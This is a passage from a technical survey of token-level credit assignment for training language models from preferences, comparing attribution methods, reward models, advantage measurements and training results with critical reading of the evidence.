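Here w_t is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. Clipping limits how far any token can depart from the average. This reduces the damage from a wrong share but also limits the credit a decisive token can get.

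The network learns its token weights together with the policy, from a loss of −A log π for each token. If it minimizes that loss as written, it will shift weight toward tokens that are already likely under the policy when the response is good, and toward unlikely tokens when the response is bad, regardless of which words influenced the judge.

**Gradient attribution** measures how the score would change if a neutral token replaced the original. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, call their version P2T. It starts from a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, so it divides step scores and not judgments of whole responses. Testing every replacement separately would need one run of the model per token. P2T estimates them all in a single forward and backward pass:

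Iᵢ ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀),

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and e₀ the embedding of a padding token. This linear estimate can be poor when the score curves sharply between the two.

Even exact replacements needn't add up to the score. If a blank in either step of a correct proof loses the point, each step has an influence of 1 and the two add up to 2. P2T avoids this by converting the sizes of the influences into shares wᵢ that sum to 1 within a step. With a step score of R_s, the token reward is

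R_s + 0.5 × wᵢ × R_s.

Every token gets the full step score before the adjustment, so the total for a step of n tokens is (n + 0.5)R_s. With a score of 1, a 100-token step totals 100.5 and a 10-token step totals 10.5. P2T adds each reward directly to its token's advantage instead of summing the rewards along the response, but a longer step still contributes more in total.

The adjustment is also small in long steps. In a 100-token step, the average reward is 1.005, and a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 1.1. P2T is mostly a step reward with a slight emphasis on influential tokens. Wu and colleagues keep the full step score to limit the harm from noisy influence estimates.

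P2T uses only the size of each token's influence, not its sign, so a token that lowered the score of a good step gets more reward than one that had no effect. Wu and colleagues found that a version that kept the signs worked less well in training, possibly because the positive and negative adjustments didn't balance within a step.

### Signals from another prompt or model

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get token signals from a source that doesn't use the judgments at all. They show a language model a finished answer with instructions to rewrite it, once to make it better and once to make it worse. They then compare the probability of each original token under the two prompts. With probabilities p₊ and p₋, the signal is

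p₊ / (p₊ + p₋) − 0.5.

A token with probability 0.3 under the "better" prompt and 0.1 under the "worse" prompt gets a signal of 0.25. The signal always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Zhou and colleagues point out that these signals needn't add up to the reward implied by the preference data, and they don't use the signals alone as rewards.

T-REG adds these token-level signals to DPO as a regularizer, a loss term that raises the probability of tokens with positive signals and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The term's weight falls as the policy's implied reward for the preferred response rises relative to that for the other response. Before a tunable overall factor is applied, the weight is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and 0.12 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2.

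With unlimited comparisons of every response, the DPO log-ratios are unique, so T-REG's extra term could change them only by making the policy fit the comparisons less well. With real data, the term also uses the model's prompted output to assign credit that the comparisons do not determine. The prompts describe a better answer as helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and a worse one as verbose, among other faults. T-REG is therefore likely to favor brevity when assigning credit, even if the people who made the comparisons had no such preference.

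To see how much the token rewards depend on the model's own biases, a trainer could swap in a different model or remove "concise" from the prompt, then check which rewards change.

### When advantages are the goal

A designer can reasonably aim to compute advantages for training rather than recover the judge's local rewards. Unlimited judgments determine these advantages once the policy is specified. Choosing Φ to be an expected or optimal value is then part of defining the target, so the result is not wrong merely because it differs from the judge's own marks.

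This defense applies to DPO's log-ratios, which are optimal advantages under the drift penalty if the policy fits the judge's preferences exactly. It applies to RTO's log-ratio term for the same reason. It also applies to RUDDER when the predictor gives the expected return of a stated policy. It applies to RED only if the reward model's prefix scores are expected final scores, which ordinary training on whole responses doesn't ensure. In T-REG, it applies to the DPO part but not to the changes that come from the extra prompts.

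At any single prefix, averaged even spreading ranks the next tokens in the same order as their advantages, since both orders follow the Q-values, but its rewards don't add up correctly along a response. Randomized return decomposition is meant to produce step rewards that add up to the score, so it assumes that the judge's return has at least approximately that form. The methods that divide a finished response (attention shares, Shapley values, S2T-RLHF and P2T) explain the score of the one continuation the model wrote, whereas an advantage averages over the ways a response could continue.

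Choosing advantages as the goal also changes what a trainer can conclude from a token's score. If "Great question!" has a negative advantage, the reason may be that the judge dislikes flattery, or only that the policy tends to write worse answers after opening that way.

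## Experiments that check token credit against a known value

To check whether "Great question!" should have a negative score, we need a trustworthy value to compare the score with. Researchers have used three kinds of reference value, which suit different targets.

| Reference value | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A reward or mistake that the experimenter put in a known place | The judge's local reward |
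| The average result of many continuations from the same prefix | The advantage, for the policy that writes the continuations |
| A person's mark on each step | The local reward, reduced to right or wrong |

Whether the credit is a useful training signal is a separate question, and only a training run can answer it directly.

### Planted rewards and known mistakes

The planted-reward test borrowed from seismology would be the cleanest, but no published study appears to have run it on text.

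Researchers routinely generate judgments from a known reward in simulated control tasks. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), for example, collects up to 324 runs of varying quality by making a trained agent act at random anywhere from none to all of the time. It then uses the known reward to label every pair of runs, which gives 52,326 pairs for the largest set.

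*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this kind of experiment with text, because it trains a model on several automatic checks that each concern a small part of the response. For each check, the method computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the information behind that check in the prompt. Tokens whose probabilities change most get the largest share of that check's credit. In one example, a model wrote a database query that read from a nonexistent table called "telefone", and the penalty fell mainly on that word and on the columns the query selected. But the method had the database's error message and a correct query, so it didn't have to infer the location of the mistake from a total reward.

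Reward models trained only on whole-response judgments have been tested on a few answers with known mistakes. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored an answer that had 10 in place of 8. The standard reward model's score fluctuated throughout the answer. The score from a second model, trained with extra penalties, fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. In an algebra problem where one line went from 2y = 2 to y = 2, this second model's score dropped at the tokens that introduced the error.

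Another of Nikulkov's examples shows why these scores aren't local rewards. When a model is asked for the capital of Italy and answers "It is Rome", the score drops on "It is" and partly recovers on "Rome". "It is" is hardly a mistake, but the drop makes sense as a change in the expected final score, because this reward model scores short, direct answers higher.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also shows DPO's log-ratio rewards for one pair of responses. The rewards were nearly uniform, although several wrong tokens in the losing response, such as "13", got lower ones. The example is meant to illustrate the benefits of a competing method. Single examples like these show that a method can locate an obvious mistake, but not how often it does.

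### Log-ratio rewards under changes of wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing a response's reward in controlled tests on a larger scale. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's hidden representation of the whole text, a list of numbers that largely reflects the text's meaning. A log-ratio model uses β log(π/π_ref), the sum of DPO's token rewards. Both start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, so any difference in their rankings comes from how they compute the reward.

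The theory follows one small training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and asks how the reward of some other response ȳ changes. Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations h fixed. The explicit reward then changes in proportion to

h(ȳ) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)).

A response whose representation is closer to the preferred one gains, whatever words it uses.

For the log-ratio model, the change is a sum over all pairings of a token in ȳ with a token in a training response. Pairings with y⁺ count positively and pairings with y⁻ negatively. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two prefixes multiplied by

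ρ = 1[same token] − p(a | prefix of b) − p(b | prefix of a) + Σ_v p(v | prefix of a) p(v | prefix of b),

where a is the token in ȳ and b the token in the training response. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that after each of two similar prefixes, the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of one half each, and that "Yes" was the preferred answer. For "Yes", ρ is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. For "Sure", it is 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½. Rewarding "Yes" therefore lowers the reward of "Sure" by about as much as it raises the reward of "Yes", even though the two mean the same thing, because next-token probabilities must sum to 1 and raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other.

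Razin and colleagues also prove that, when responses are one token long, a log-ratio model never learns to rank one token above another if neither appeared in training. Its accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 percent. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

In their first experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and labeled the agreeing ones as preferred. They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio models ranked only 2.2 percent correctly on training prompts and 1.9 percent on new ones. Guessing would have given 50 percent,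 so training had taught the log-ratio models to prefer the wrong answer when the wording changed.

The second experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat data, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Log-ratio |
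|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Log-ratio models did worse when the wording changed within a subject, as the theory predicts. But they did about 10 points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. When models trained on mathematics had to judge chat and code, both kinds performed close to chance. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't be the only difference between them, and Razin and colleagues don't explain what else differs.

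One experiment ruled out a popular explanation, that log-ratio models do badly because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. It trained a log-ratio model and an explicit model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio model ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, even though it never produced a correct cycle.

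Nikulkov found the same gap on a different preference dataset and in larger models. At 32 billion parameters, a log-ratio model correctly ranked 82.6 percent of pairs of complete responses, and a standard reward model 93.5 percent. Given only the first half of each response, the log-ratio model ranked 78.3 percent correctly and the standard model 60.1 percent. This fits the earlier result that unlimited comparisons determine a log-ratio model's token rewards but not a standard model's prefix scores.

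All these figures measure how well models rank whole or half responses, so they are indirect evidence about token credit. If a judge cares only about meaning and the model ranks a paraphrased pair wrongly, some of the model's token rewards must be wrong, because they add up to the wrong totals. But a correct ranking doesn't show that the individual rewards are correct.

### Continuing from the middle of a response

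Repeated continuations from the same prefix measure advantages directly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) used them to check value networks, the learned predictors that standard PPO uses to calculate advantages. The networks barely beat guessing at identifying the best of several possible next steps. VinePPO therefore replaces the network with the average result of fresh continuations.

Such averages also have errors. Zhang notes that feeding text back into the model that wrote it may not exactly restore the internal state the model had when writing it. Zhang therefore asks researchers to report a noise floor, which shows how much estimates differ when only the replay changes.

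He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, made one of the largest sets of these measurements. The model Qwen3-1.7B attempted 1,200 mathematics problems five times each. He and Li chose equal numbers of problems with zero, one, two, three, four and five correct solutions, so half of the 6,000 solutions were correct. They took about five reasoning steps from each solution, leaving out the last step because it usually contains the answer. For each of these 30,000 steps, they ran 128 continuations from just before the step and 128 from just after it. The difference between the two success rates estimates the step's advantage.

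The mean advantage was +0.032 in correct solutions and −0.021 in wrong ones. The sizes are more informative than the signs, which are expected. The advantage averages to zero over everything a policy might write at a prefix, and helpful steps are more common in solutions that end up correct.

The mean advantages are small compared with the noise. At a success rate of one half, each average over 128 continuations has a standard error of √(0.25/128) = 0.044. The difference between two averages has a standard error of √(0.5/128) = 0.0625, about twice the mean advantage in correct solutions and three times the mean in wrong ones. For an advantage of 0.032 to equal two standard errors, each prefix would need about 2,000 continuations. He and Li's worst-case bound for getting its sign right with 95 percent confidence requires about 7,200.

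The averages over about 15,000 steps are much more reliable, because continuation noise adds less than 0.001 to their standard errors. The counts of signs are harder to interpret, because a step with no effect would usually get a positive or negative estimate by chance. In correct solutions, 51.6 percent of steps had a positive estimate and 32.6 percent had a negative one.

### How well cheap signals track measured advantages

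Sampling 256 continuations for every step takes too much compute to do during training, so He and Li looked for a signal that takes less. The best one was a probe that appended "Therefore, the answer is" and the reference answer after each step, and recorded how much probability the model gave that answer. The rise in this probability over a step had a correlation of 0.246 with the measured advantage in correct solutions and 0.211 in wrong ones, so it accounts for about 6 and 4 percent of the variation in advantage between steps, even though the probe uses the correct answer.

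Noise in the advantages explains little of this weakness. Because the expected advantage at each prefix is zero, the mean advantage in correct solutions multiplied by the success rate should equal the mean squared advantage. That gives 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.016, so a typical step has an advantage of about 0.13 in magnitude, or 0.10 if calculated from wrong solutions. The noise variance is at most 0.0039, so removing it would raise the correlations only to about 0.27 and 0.25. The calculation is approximate because He and Li excluded problems for which any solution ran past the length limit. Some steps clearly matter a good deal, and the probe misses most of the differences between them.

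Signals from a stronger model did worse. The same probe with a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave correlations of 0.178 and 0.131. He and Li also averaged the log-ratio between the teacher's and the student's token probabilities over each step. The exponential of this average had a correlation of −0.092 with the advantage in correct solutions and +0.109 in wrong ones. In correct solutions, the steps to which the teacher gave higher probability than the student did tended to be slightly worse for the student. The log-ratio has the same form as a DPO token reward, but the teacher was not trained on preferences with the student as its reference model, so the result doesn't test DPO's theory.

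He and Li also had the teacher rewrite each step and let the student continue from there. Rewriting a step raised the student's success rate by an average of 0.064 in wrong solutions and 0.007 in correct ones. Signals computed from the student's original step barely predicted this gain, with no correlation above 0.08.

### The case for steps over tokens

He and Li measured steps because they think that measuring tokens would be hopelessly expensive. The change in expected success over a step of m tokens is the sum of the changes at its tokens:

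A_step = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_m.

If the tokens share the effect evenly, each δ is A_step/m. The number of continuations needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so testing one token takes m² times as many as testing the whole step, and testing all m tokens takes m³ times as many. For a step of 20 tokens with an advantage of 0.1, detecting the whole effect at two standard errors takes about 200 continuations from each prefix, while detecting one token's share of 0.005 takes about 80,000.

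He and Li acknowledge that the argument depends on the effect being spread over many tokens. If a misplaced "not" ruins the step, that token's advantage is as large as the step's and no harder to detect. The penalty for working with tokens is therefore largest where individual tokens matter least, and it is much smaller for a trainer who only wants to find decisive tokens.

Their other objection is that tokens depend on arbitrary details of spelling. A tokenizer can split "indivisible" in several ways, and "but" may be a different token with a capital letter or a space before it. Splitting a word differently changes the credit of its parts but not their sum. The same is true of any grouping. Moving the boundary between two steps also changes their separate credits but not their sum, so the argument supports coarser units in general, not steps in particular.

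This supports the earlier prediction, at least for advantages, that credit for phrases or steps is easier to estimate than credit for tokens. Averages over many steps take even less compute to estimate. With two continuations from each prefix, 500 steps were enough to estimate the mean advantage in correct solutions to within about 0.013. Four continuations from each prefix on 250 steps, which takes the same compute, gave a slightly larger error of 0.015.

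### Checking predicted values against outcomes

A value predictor can also be checked against the one outcome that each response had. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a token-level critic, a network that predicts the return from each prefix, and gives it other solutions to the same problem. The critic's loss on new problems fell as it was given more solutions, with a scaling exponent of about −0.16. If the loss itself follows that power law, doubling the number of solutions cuts it by about 10 percent. The paper presents this as better credit assignment, but says that the loss alone doesn't establish that the critic can predict values token by token. As with RUDDER's predictor, a critic can be accurate on average and still get most of the small differences between neighboring predictions wrong.

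Nikulkov checked whether the penalized models' prefix scores equal the expected final score. In a check for bias, early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, and the gap closed as the text went on. This isn't evidence of a fault, because a perfect predictor would show the same pattern. The check sorts responses by how they turned out, which is information that wasn't available when the early scores were computed.

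A better check is whether the remaining error is correlated with the score. For a true expected value it wouldn't be, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. When a prefix had a high score, the final score tended to be higher still. The prefix scores are too close to their average, so differences between them will tend to understate the advantages. The score also often jumped at the end-of-response token. Nikulkov explains that until then the response could still have added something right or wrong. The jump is therefore reasonable as an advantage, but it would be strange as a local reward.

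### Human marks on reasoning steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. People judged mathematical solutions one step at a time and stopped at the first error.

ProcessBench, a later benchmark, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that calls every solution correct gets 100 percent on the correct solutions and 0 on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

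Nikulkov used the benchmark to compare several ways of getting step scores from outcome labels, which record only whether the final answer was right. The table gives each method's average F1 over the benchmark's four sets of problems.

| Training labels | How the model scores steps | Base model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Predicted final score | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 |
| Outcomes | Log-ratios from DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 |
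| Outcomes | Attention shares | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | Direct prediction | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 56.5 |

The attention shares come from the method of Chan and colleagues. Nikulkov applied it to the same trained model that scored 44.9 with its own prefix scores, so the 20-point drop comes only from changing how the model's output was converted into step scores. The drop is consistent with a limitation of attention shares, which can't give positive credit to one part of a response and negative credit to another.

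The log-ratio result is puzzling because the theory requires dividing by the reference model's probabilities, yet leaving out that division lowered the average only from 43.2 to 42.8. The version without the division did much worse on GSM8K, the easiest set of problems, but better on the two hardest sets.

The gap between outcome labels and human labels is less clear than it looks in the table, because the base models differ. Two process reward models built on the same Llama model and trained with step labels scored only 28.4 and 26.6. The outcome-trained models also benefited somewhat from step labels, because Nikulkov chose each one's decision rule and threshold to maximize its F1 on GSM8K.

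Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, made a closer comparison of two models trained from Qwen3-4B. One learned from outcomes alone, using the final result as the target for every step. The other learned from a fifth of PRM800K. Gan and colleagues also used both models to guide a beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

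| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Beam search accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 37.6 | 75.2 |
| Human step labels | 56.6 | 59.8 |

The model trained on outcomes was 19 points worse at finding errors but 15 points better at guiding a search, probably because the two tests measure different things. Training on outcomes teaches a model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, which is what a search needs. A person instead marks whether each step is valid. If the writer will soon correct a mistake, the person still marks it as an error, but it hardly lowers the chance of success. A low ProcessBench score therefore doesn't prove that a model estimates advantages badly.

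Labels made from continuations show the same mismatch. Math-Shepherd marks a step as good if sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. *FreePRM* (2025) reports that a model trained on those labels had an F1 of 28.9. The FreePRM model, which uses provisional step labels derived from outcomes, scored 24.1 points higher but still below a model trained on PRM800K.

### What the model's structure adds

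Gan and colleagues' own method shows how much a built-in assumption can contribute. It treats the reasoning after each step as either valid or invalid. For every step t, the network predicts a probability α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability β that it repairs invalid reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t, with p₀ = 1.

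An outcome label constrains only the last p. For a single failed solution, a break at the first step and a break at the last step fit the label equally well, so the network has to learn to locate the break using features that many solutions share.

This model scored 56.2 on ProcessBench when trained on outcomes alone. The ordinary model trained on human step labels scored 56.6, and the simpler outcome-trained model scored 37.6. Adding human labels raised the first model's score to 65.8. However, the outcome labels were unusually clean because a 72-billion-parameter reward model had helped filter the solutions.

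The same ablation supports the prediction that a model can fit judgments well and still assign credit to the wrong places. Without human step labels, the ProcessBench score fell by 9.6 points, but accuracy at choosing the best of several complete solutions fell by only 0.2, from 74.4 to 74.2, so a test of that accuracy alone would have missed almost all of the damage.

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that the model learns from outcomes through information passed back along the chain of states. The equation can be rewritten as p_t = β_t + κ_t p_{t−1}, where κ_t = 1 − α_t − β_t measures how much of the previous state carries over. In the model trained on both kinds of label, the median κ was 0.092. At that value, less than 1 percent of a change remains after two steps, so the outcome has almost no direct effect on early steps by the end of training. But blocking this route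 throughout training lowered the ProcessBench score by 4.0 points, so it may matter more earlier in training, before κ becomes small.

Much of a reward model's ability to find errors may instead come from the language model it was trained from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model without human step labels by using a language model's own ability to evaluate reasoning. The trained model's F1 on ProcessBench was 8 to 14 points higher than that of a language model asked to judge the steps. A high score from an outcome-trained model therefore does not prove that the model learned to find errors from the outcomes. Retraining it on shuffled outcome labels would show how much of its score remains when the outcomes carry no information.

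## Training runs with token rewards: gains and failures

Models trained with token rewards usually score higher on chat benchmarks than models trained with one reward per response, but the gains vary widely between base models. Several control experiments suggest that a trainer can get much of the benefit without identifying which tokens the judge liked.

### Five head-to-head comparisons

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fed token rewards back into DPO. They first train an ordinary DPO model and compute its log-ratio reward r̂ for each token. They then train a second model with the DPO loss, multiplying each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and by 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. RTO, RED and T-REG came earlier, in 2024, and S2T-RLHF came later, in 2026.

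Most of these teams used AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder queries. On both benchmarks, a strong language model judges the new model's answers against those of a fixed version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the new model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled score that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

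| Method | Models | Training data | Baseline | Result, with the baseline second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | PPO | AlpacaEval 2: 27.0 and 19.5; Arena-Hard: 20.3 and 16.2 |
| RED | LLaMA 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Nectar, TL;DR, SafeRLHF | PPO | From no gain to a large one, judged by GPT-4 |
| T-REG | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback prompts | DPO | AlpacaEval 2: 50.8 and 47.0; Arena-Hard: 40.3 and 35.9 |
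| T-REG | Gemma 2 9B | UltraFeedback prompts | DPO | AlpacaEval 2: 70.3 and 68.9; Arena-Hard: 60.2 and 58.6 |
| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | UltraFeedback prompts | DPO | AlpacaEval 2: gains of 1.7 to 6.2; Arena-Hard: gains of 2.2 to 4.3 |
| S2T-RLHF | Gemma 2 9B | HH-RLHF | PPO | 51.1 percent wins and 39.5 percent losses, judged by a larger reward model |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled for RTO and T-REG but not for TGDPO. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, so a lead of two or three points on one benchmark is weak evidence. These scores also have no reported spread across training runs with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but only for their measures of training stability. No model in the table has more than 9 billion parameters,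 so the results may not hold for today's much larger models.

**RTO** did less well when another team ran it. In the original experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it beat DPO by 9.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. When Zhou and colleagues reran it to compare it with T-REG, it beat DPO on that benchmark by 2.2 points with Llama 3 but lost by 1.3 with Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO by 1.7 points with Llama 3 and 4.5 with Gemma 2. The rerun started from models that already followed instructions well, which may have left less room for improvement.

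Zhong and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare 100 summaries. RTO won 67 percent of its comparisons with PPO, but PPO won only 41 percent against the model it had started from, so PPO training had probably made the summaries worse. RTO also won 61 percent of its comparisons with DPO, which is better evidence for RTO.

**RED** gives the most uneven results. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its starting model. The table shows the lead (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) and the average score from the reward model used in training.

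| Task and base model | Lead, PPO | Lead, RED | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 2.0 | 39.0 | 1.46 | 3.48 |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 3.97 | 5.63 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 15.0 | 33.0 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 0.62 | 1.67 |

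The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two leads has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so the first row shows a clear gain, the two summary gains are suggestive, and the other three rows show no gain. Li and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is true of the reward scores but not of GPT-4's judgments.

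S2T-RLHF beat ordinary PPO by 3 to 12 points on all five sets of prompts that Chen and colleagues tried. It lost three of ten comparisons with two methods that assign credit to single tokens. The runs had equal numbers of training steps, but S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per step and PPO took 11.7. PPO could take about 1,800 steps in the time S2T-RLHF needs for 1,000, and nobody has published a comparison of the two at equal training time.

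TGDPO beat DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons of win rates across three benchmarks. The exception was on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, where one Llama 3 model had a win rate of 45.0 percent with TGDPO and 46.3 percent with DPO. TGDPO also held up better under overtraining. When Zhu and colleagues trained models with each method until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO's Arena-Hard score stayed at 34.3, while DPO's dropped from 30.4 to 17.9. The score of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, dropped from 28.7 to 2.4.

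The token rewards may not be the reason for the score of 34.3. Suppose the first DPO model made a token twice as likely. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the values that produced the 34.3, the token's reward is 0.007 and its weight in the second loss is 1.003. If the code follows the published formula, most weights are close to 1, and it is hard to see how they could change training so much. Zhu and colleagues also took the token rewards from a much weaker DPO model, which scored 26.7 on Arena-Hard instead of 30.4, and again got 34.3. They present this as robustness, but we would also expect it if the token rewards mattered little.

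Two parts of the theory behind TGDPO also need correcting. In a preferred response, a token with a negative reward still has a positive weight, so the loss raises its probability, though less strongly, rather than lowering it as Zhu and colleagues suggest. They also drop a term that depends on the pair of responses but not on the policy. This leaves the best direction of change the same for a single pair, but over a whole dataset it changes how much each pair counts, so the method no longer fits the Bradley–Terry model it started from.

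### The same total in different places

A trainer can test whether the placement of credit matters by keeping each response's total reward the same and changing how much of it each token gets. Zhong and colleagues did this with RTO. The table gives length-controlled scores for AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled scores for Arena-Hard.

| Where the reward arrives | Total reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
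|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (RTO) | Log-ratios plus reward model | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| End of each sentence | The same | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Last token | The same | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Every token (RS-PPO) | Reward model only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The first three versions have the same total reward, so RTO's lead of 5.9 and 7.2 points over the third comes from where the reward is placed. At the last token, RS-PPO subtracts the sum of the log-ratios, leaving only the reward model's score in the total, and it does about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the log-ratios help by shaping the reward, not by supplying a better total.

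A short calculation shows what that shaping does. For each token, PPO uses its critic V, the network that predicts returns, to compute

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and it estimates a token's advantage by adding up the later δ's, with the one k tokens ahead multiplied by λ^k. Adding potential shaping to the reward gives

r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) = r_t + (V + Φ)(s_{t+1}) − (V + Φ)(s_t).

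Without discounting, training on shaped rewards with critic V is the same as training on the original rewards with critic V + Φ, so RS-PPO in effect gives the critic a better initial estimate.

That head start could help because Zhong and colleagues initialize the critic from a reward model trained on complete responses, and Nikulkov found that such models rank half-finished responses far less accurately than log-ratio models do. If the head start explains RTO's gains, a PPO run with a well-trained critic should lose little by putting the whole reward on the last token. RTO's success would then be evidence that log-ratios roughly predict final results. It is not evidence about the judge's local rewards, which shaping leaves undetermined.

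Dense rewards can help even when they contain no information about which tokens earned the reward, because they give early tokens a signal. Zhong et al. and Chen et al. both set λ to 0.95. While the critic still predicts 0 everywhere, this acts like a steep discount on later rewards. In a 500-token response that scores 1, the first token's estimated advantage is practically zero if the whole reward is on the last token, and 0.04 if the trainer spreads it evenly over the response.

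Li and colleagues found that RED kept its advantage when they added random noise to the token rewards. The result fits this account, but the test is milder than it sounds. The noise had the same standard deviation as the token rewards, so the noisy rewards still had a correlation of about 0.71 with the originals. The noise was also new for every response, so it averages out over training. A consistent error, such as always crediting the comma instead of the word before it, would not average out.

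T-REG adds token signals to the DPO loss as an extra term, so it has different controls. The next table shows the lead over plain DPO for four versions, all trained from Llama 3 8B.

| Extra loss term | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| T-REG | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| T-REG with DPO's own log-ratios as the signals | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| T-REG with a constant weight for every pair | +1.0 | −0.8 |
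| Equal push for all tokens of the preferred response | −1.0 | −3.2 |

In full T-REG, the extra term fades as the model learns to tell the two responses in a pair apart. The third version keeps the same token signals but not the fading, and it loses most of the gain. Because the fading acts on whole responses, the token signals can't explain the gain alone. They do seem to contribute something, since the last version, which also gives every pair a constant weight, does 2.0 and 2.4 points worse than the third. That comparison is imperfect because the last version ignores the rejected response.

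### Token, sentence or whole response

If finer rewards are noisier, the best unit for training might lie between the token and the whole response. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for such a unit in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They consider single tokens too fine for sensible rewards, so they train a reward model on ordinary preference data to score short segments, each complete in meaning. Their models perform competitively on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but competitive performance alone does not show that segments work better than tokens.

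The RTO experiment compared rewards on each token, rewards on each sentence, and a reward on the last token alone. Token rewards did 3.2 points better than sentence rewards on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 points better on Arena-Hard, though the Arena-Hard difference is well within sampling error. Both did better than the last-token reward.

Chen and colleagues argue for sentence-level rewards, but their ablations don't show that these give the best final model. S2T-RLHF has a sentence stage and a token stage, and they could switch off either. The leads in this table are measured against ordinary PPO.

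| Shares of the sentences | Weights within a sentence | Wins | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From estimated influence | Equal | 48.5 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
| Proportional to length | Learned | 51.1 | 41.3 | 9.8 |
| Equal | Learned | 51.4 | 38.8 | 12.6 |
| From estimated influence | Learned | 53.3 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

Sentence credit alone gives a lead of 9.4 points, and token credit alone gives 9.8 or 12.6, depending on how the trainer sets the sentence shares. Using both gives 15.0. Equal sentence shares, which ignore the sentences' content, keep most of the full method's lead.

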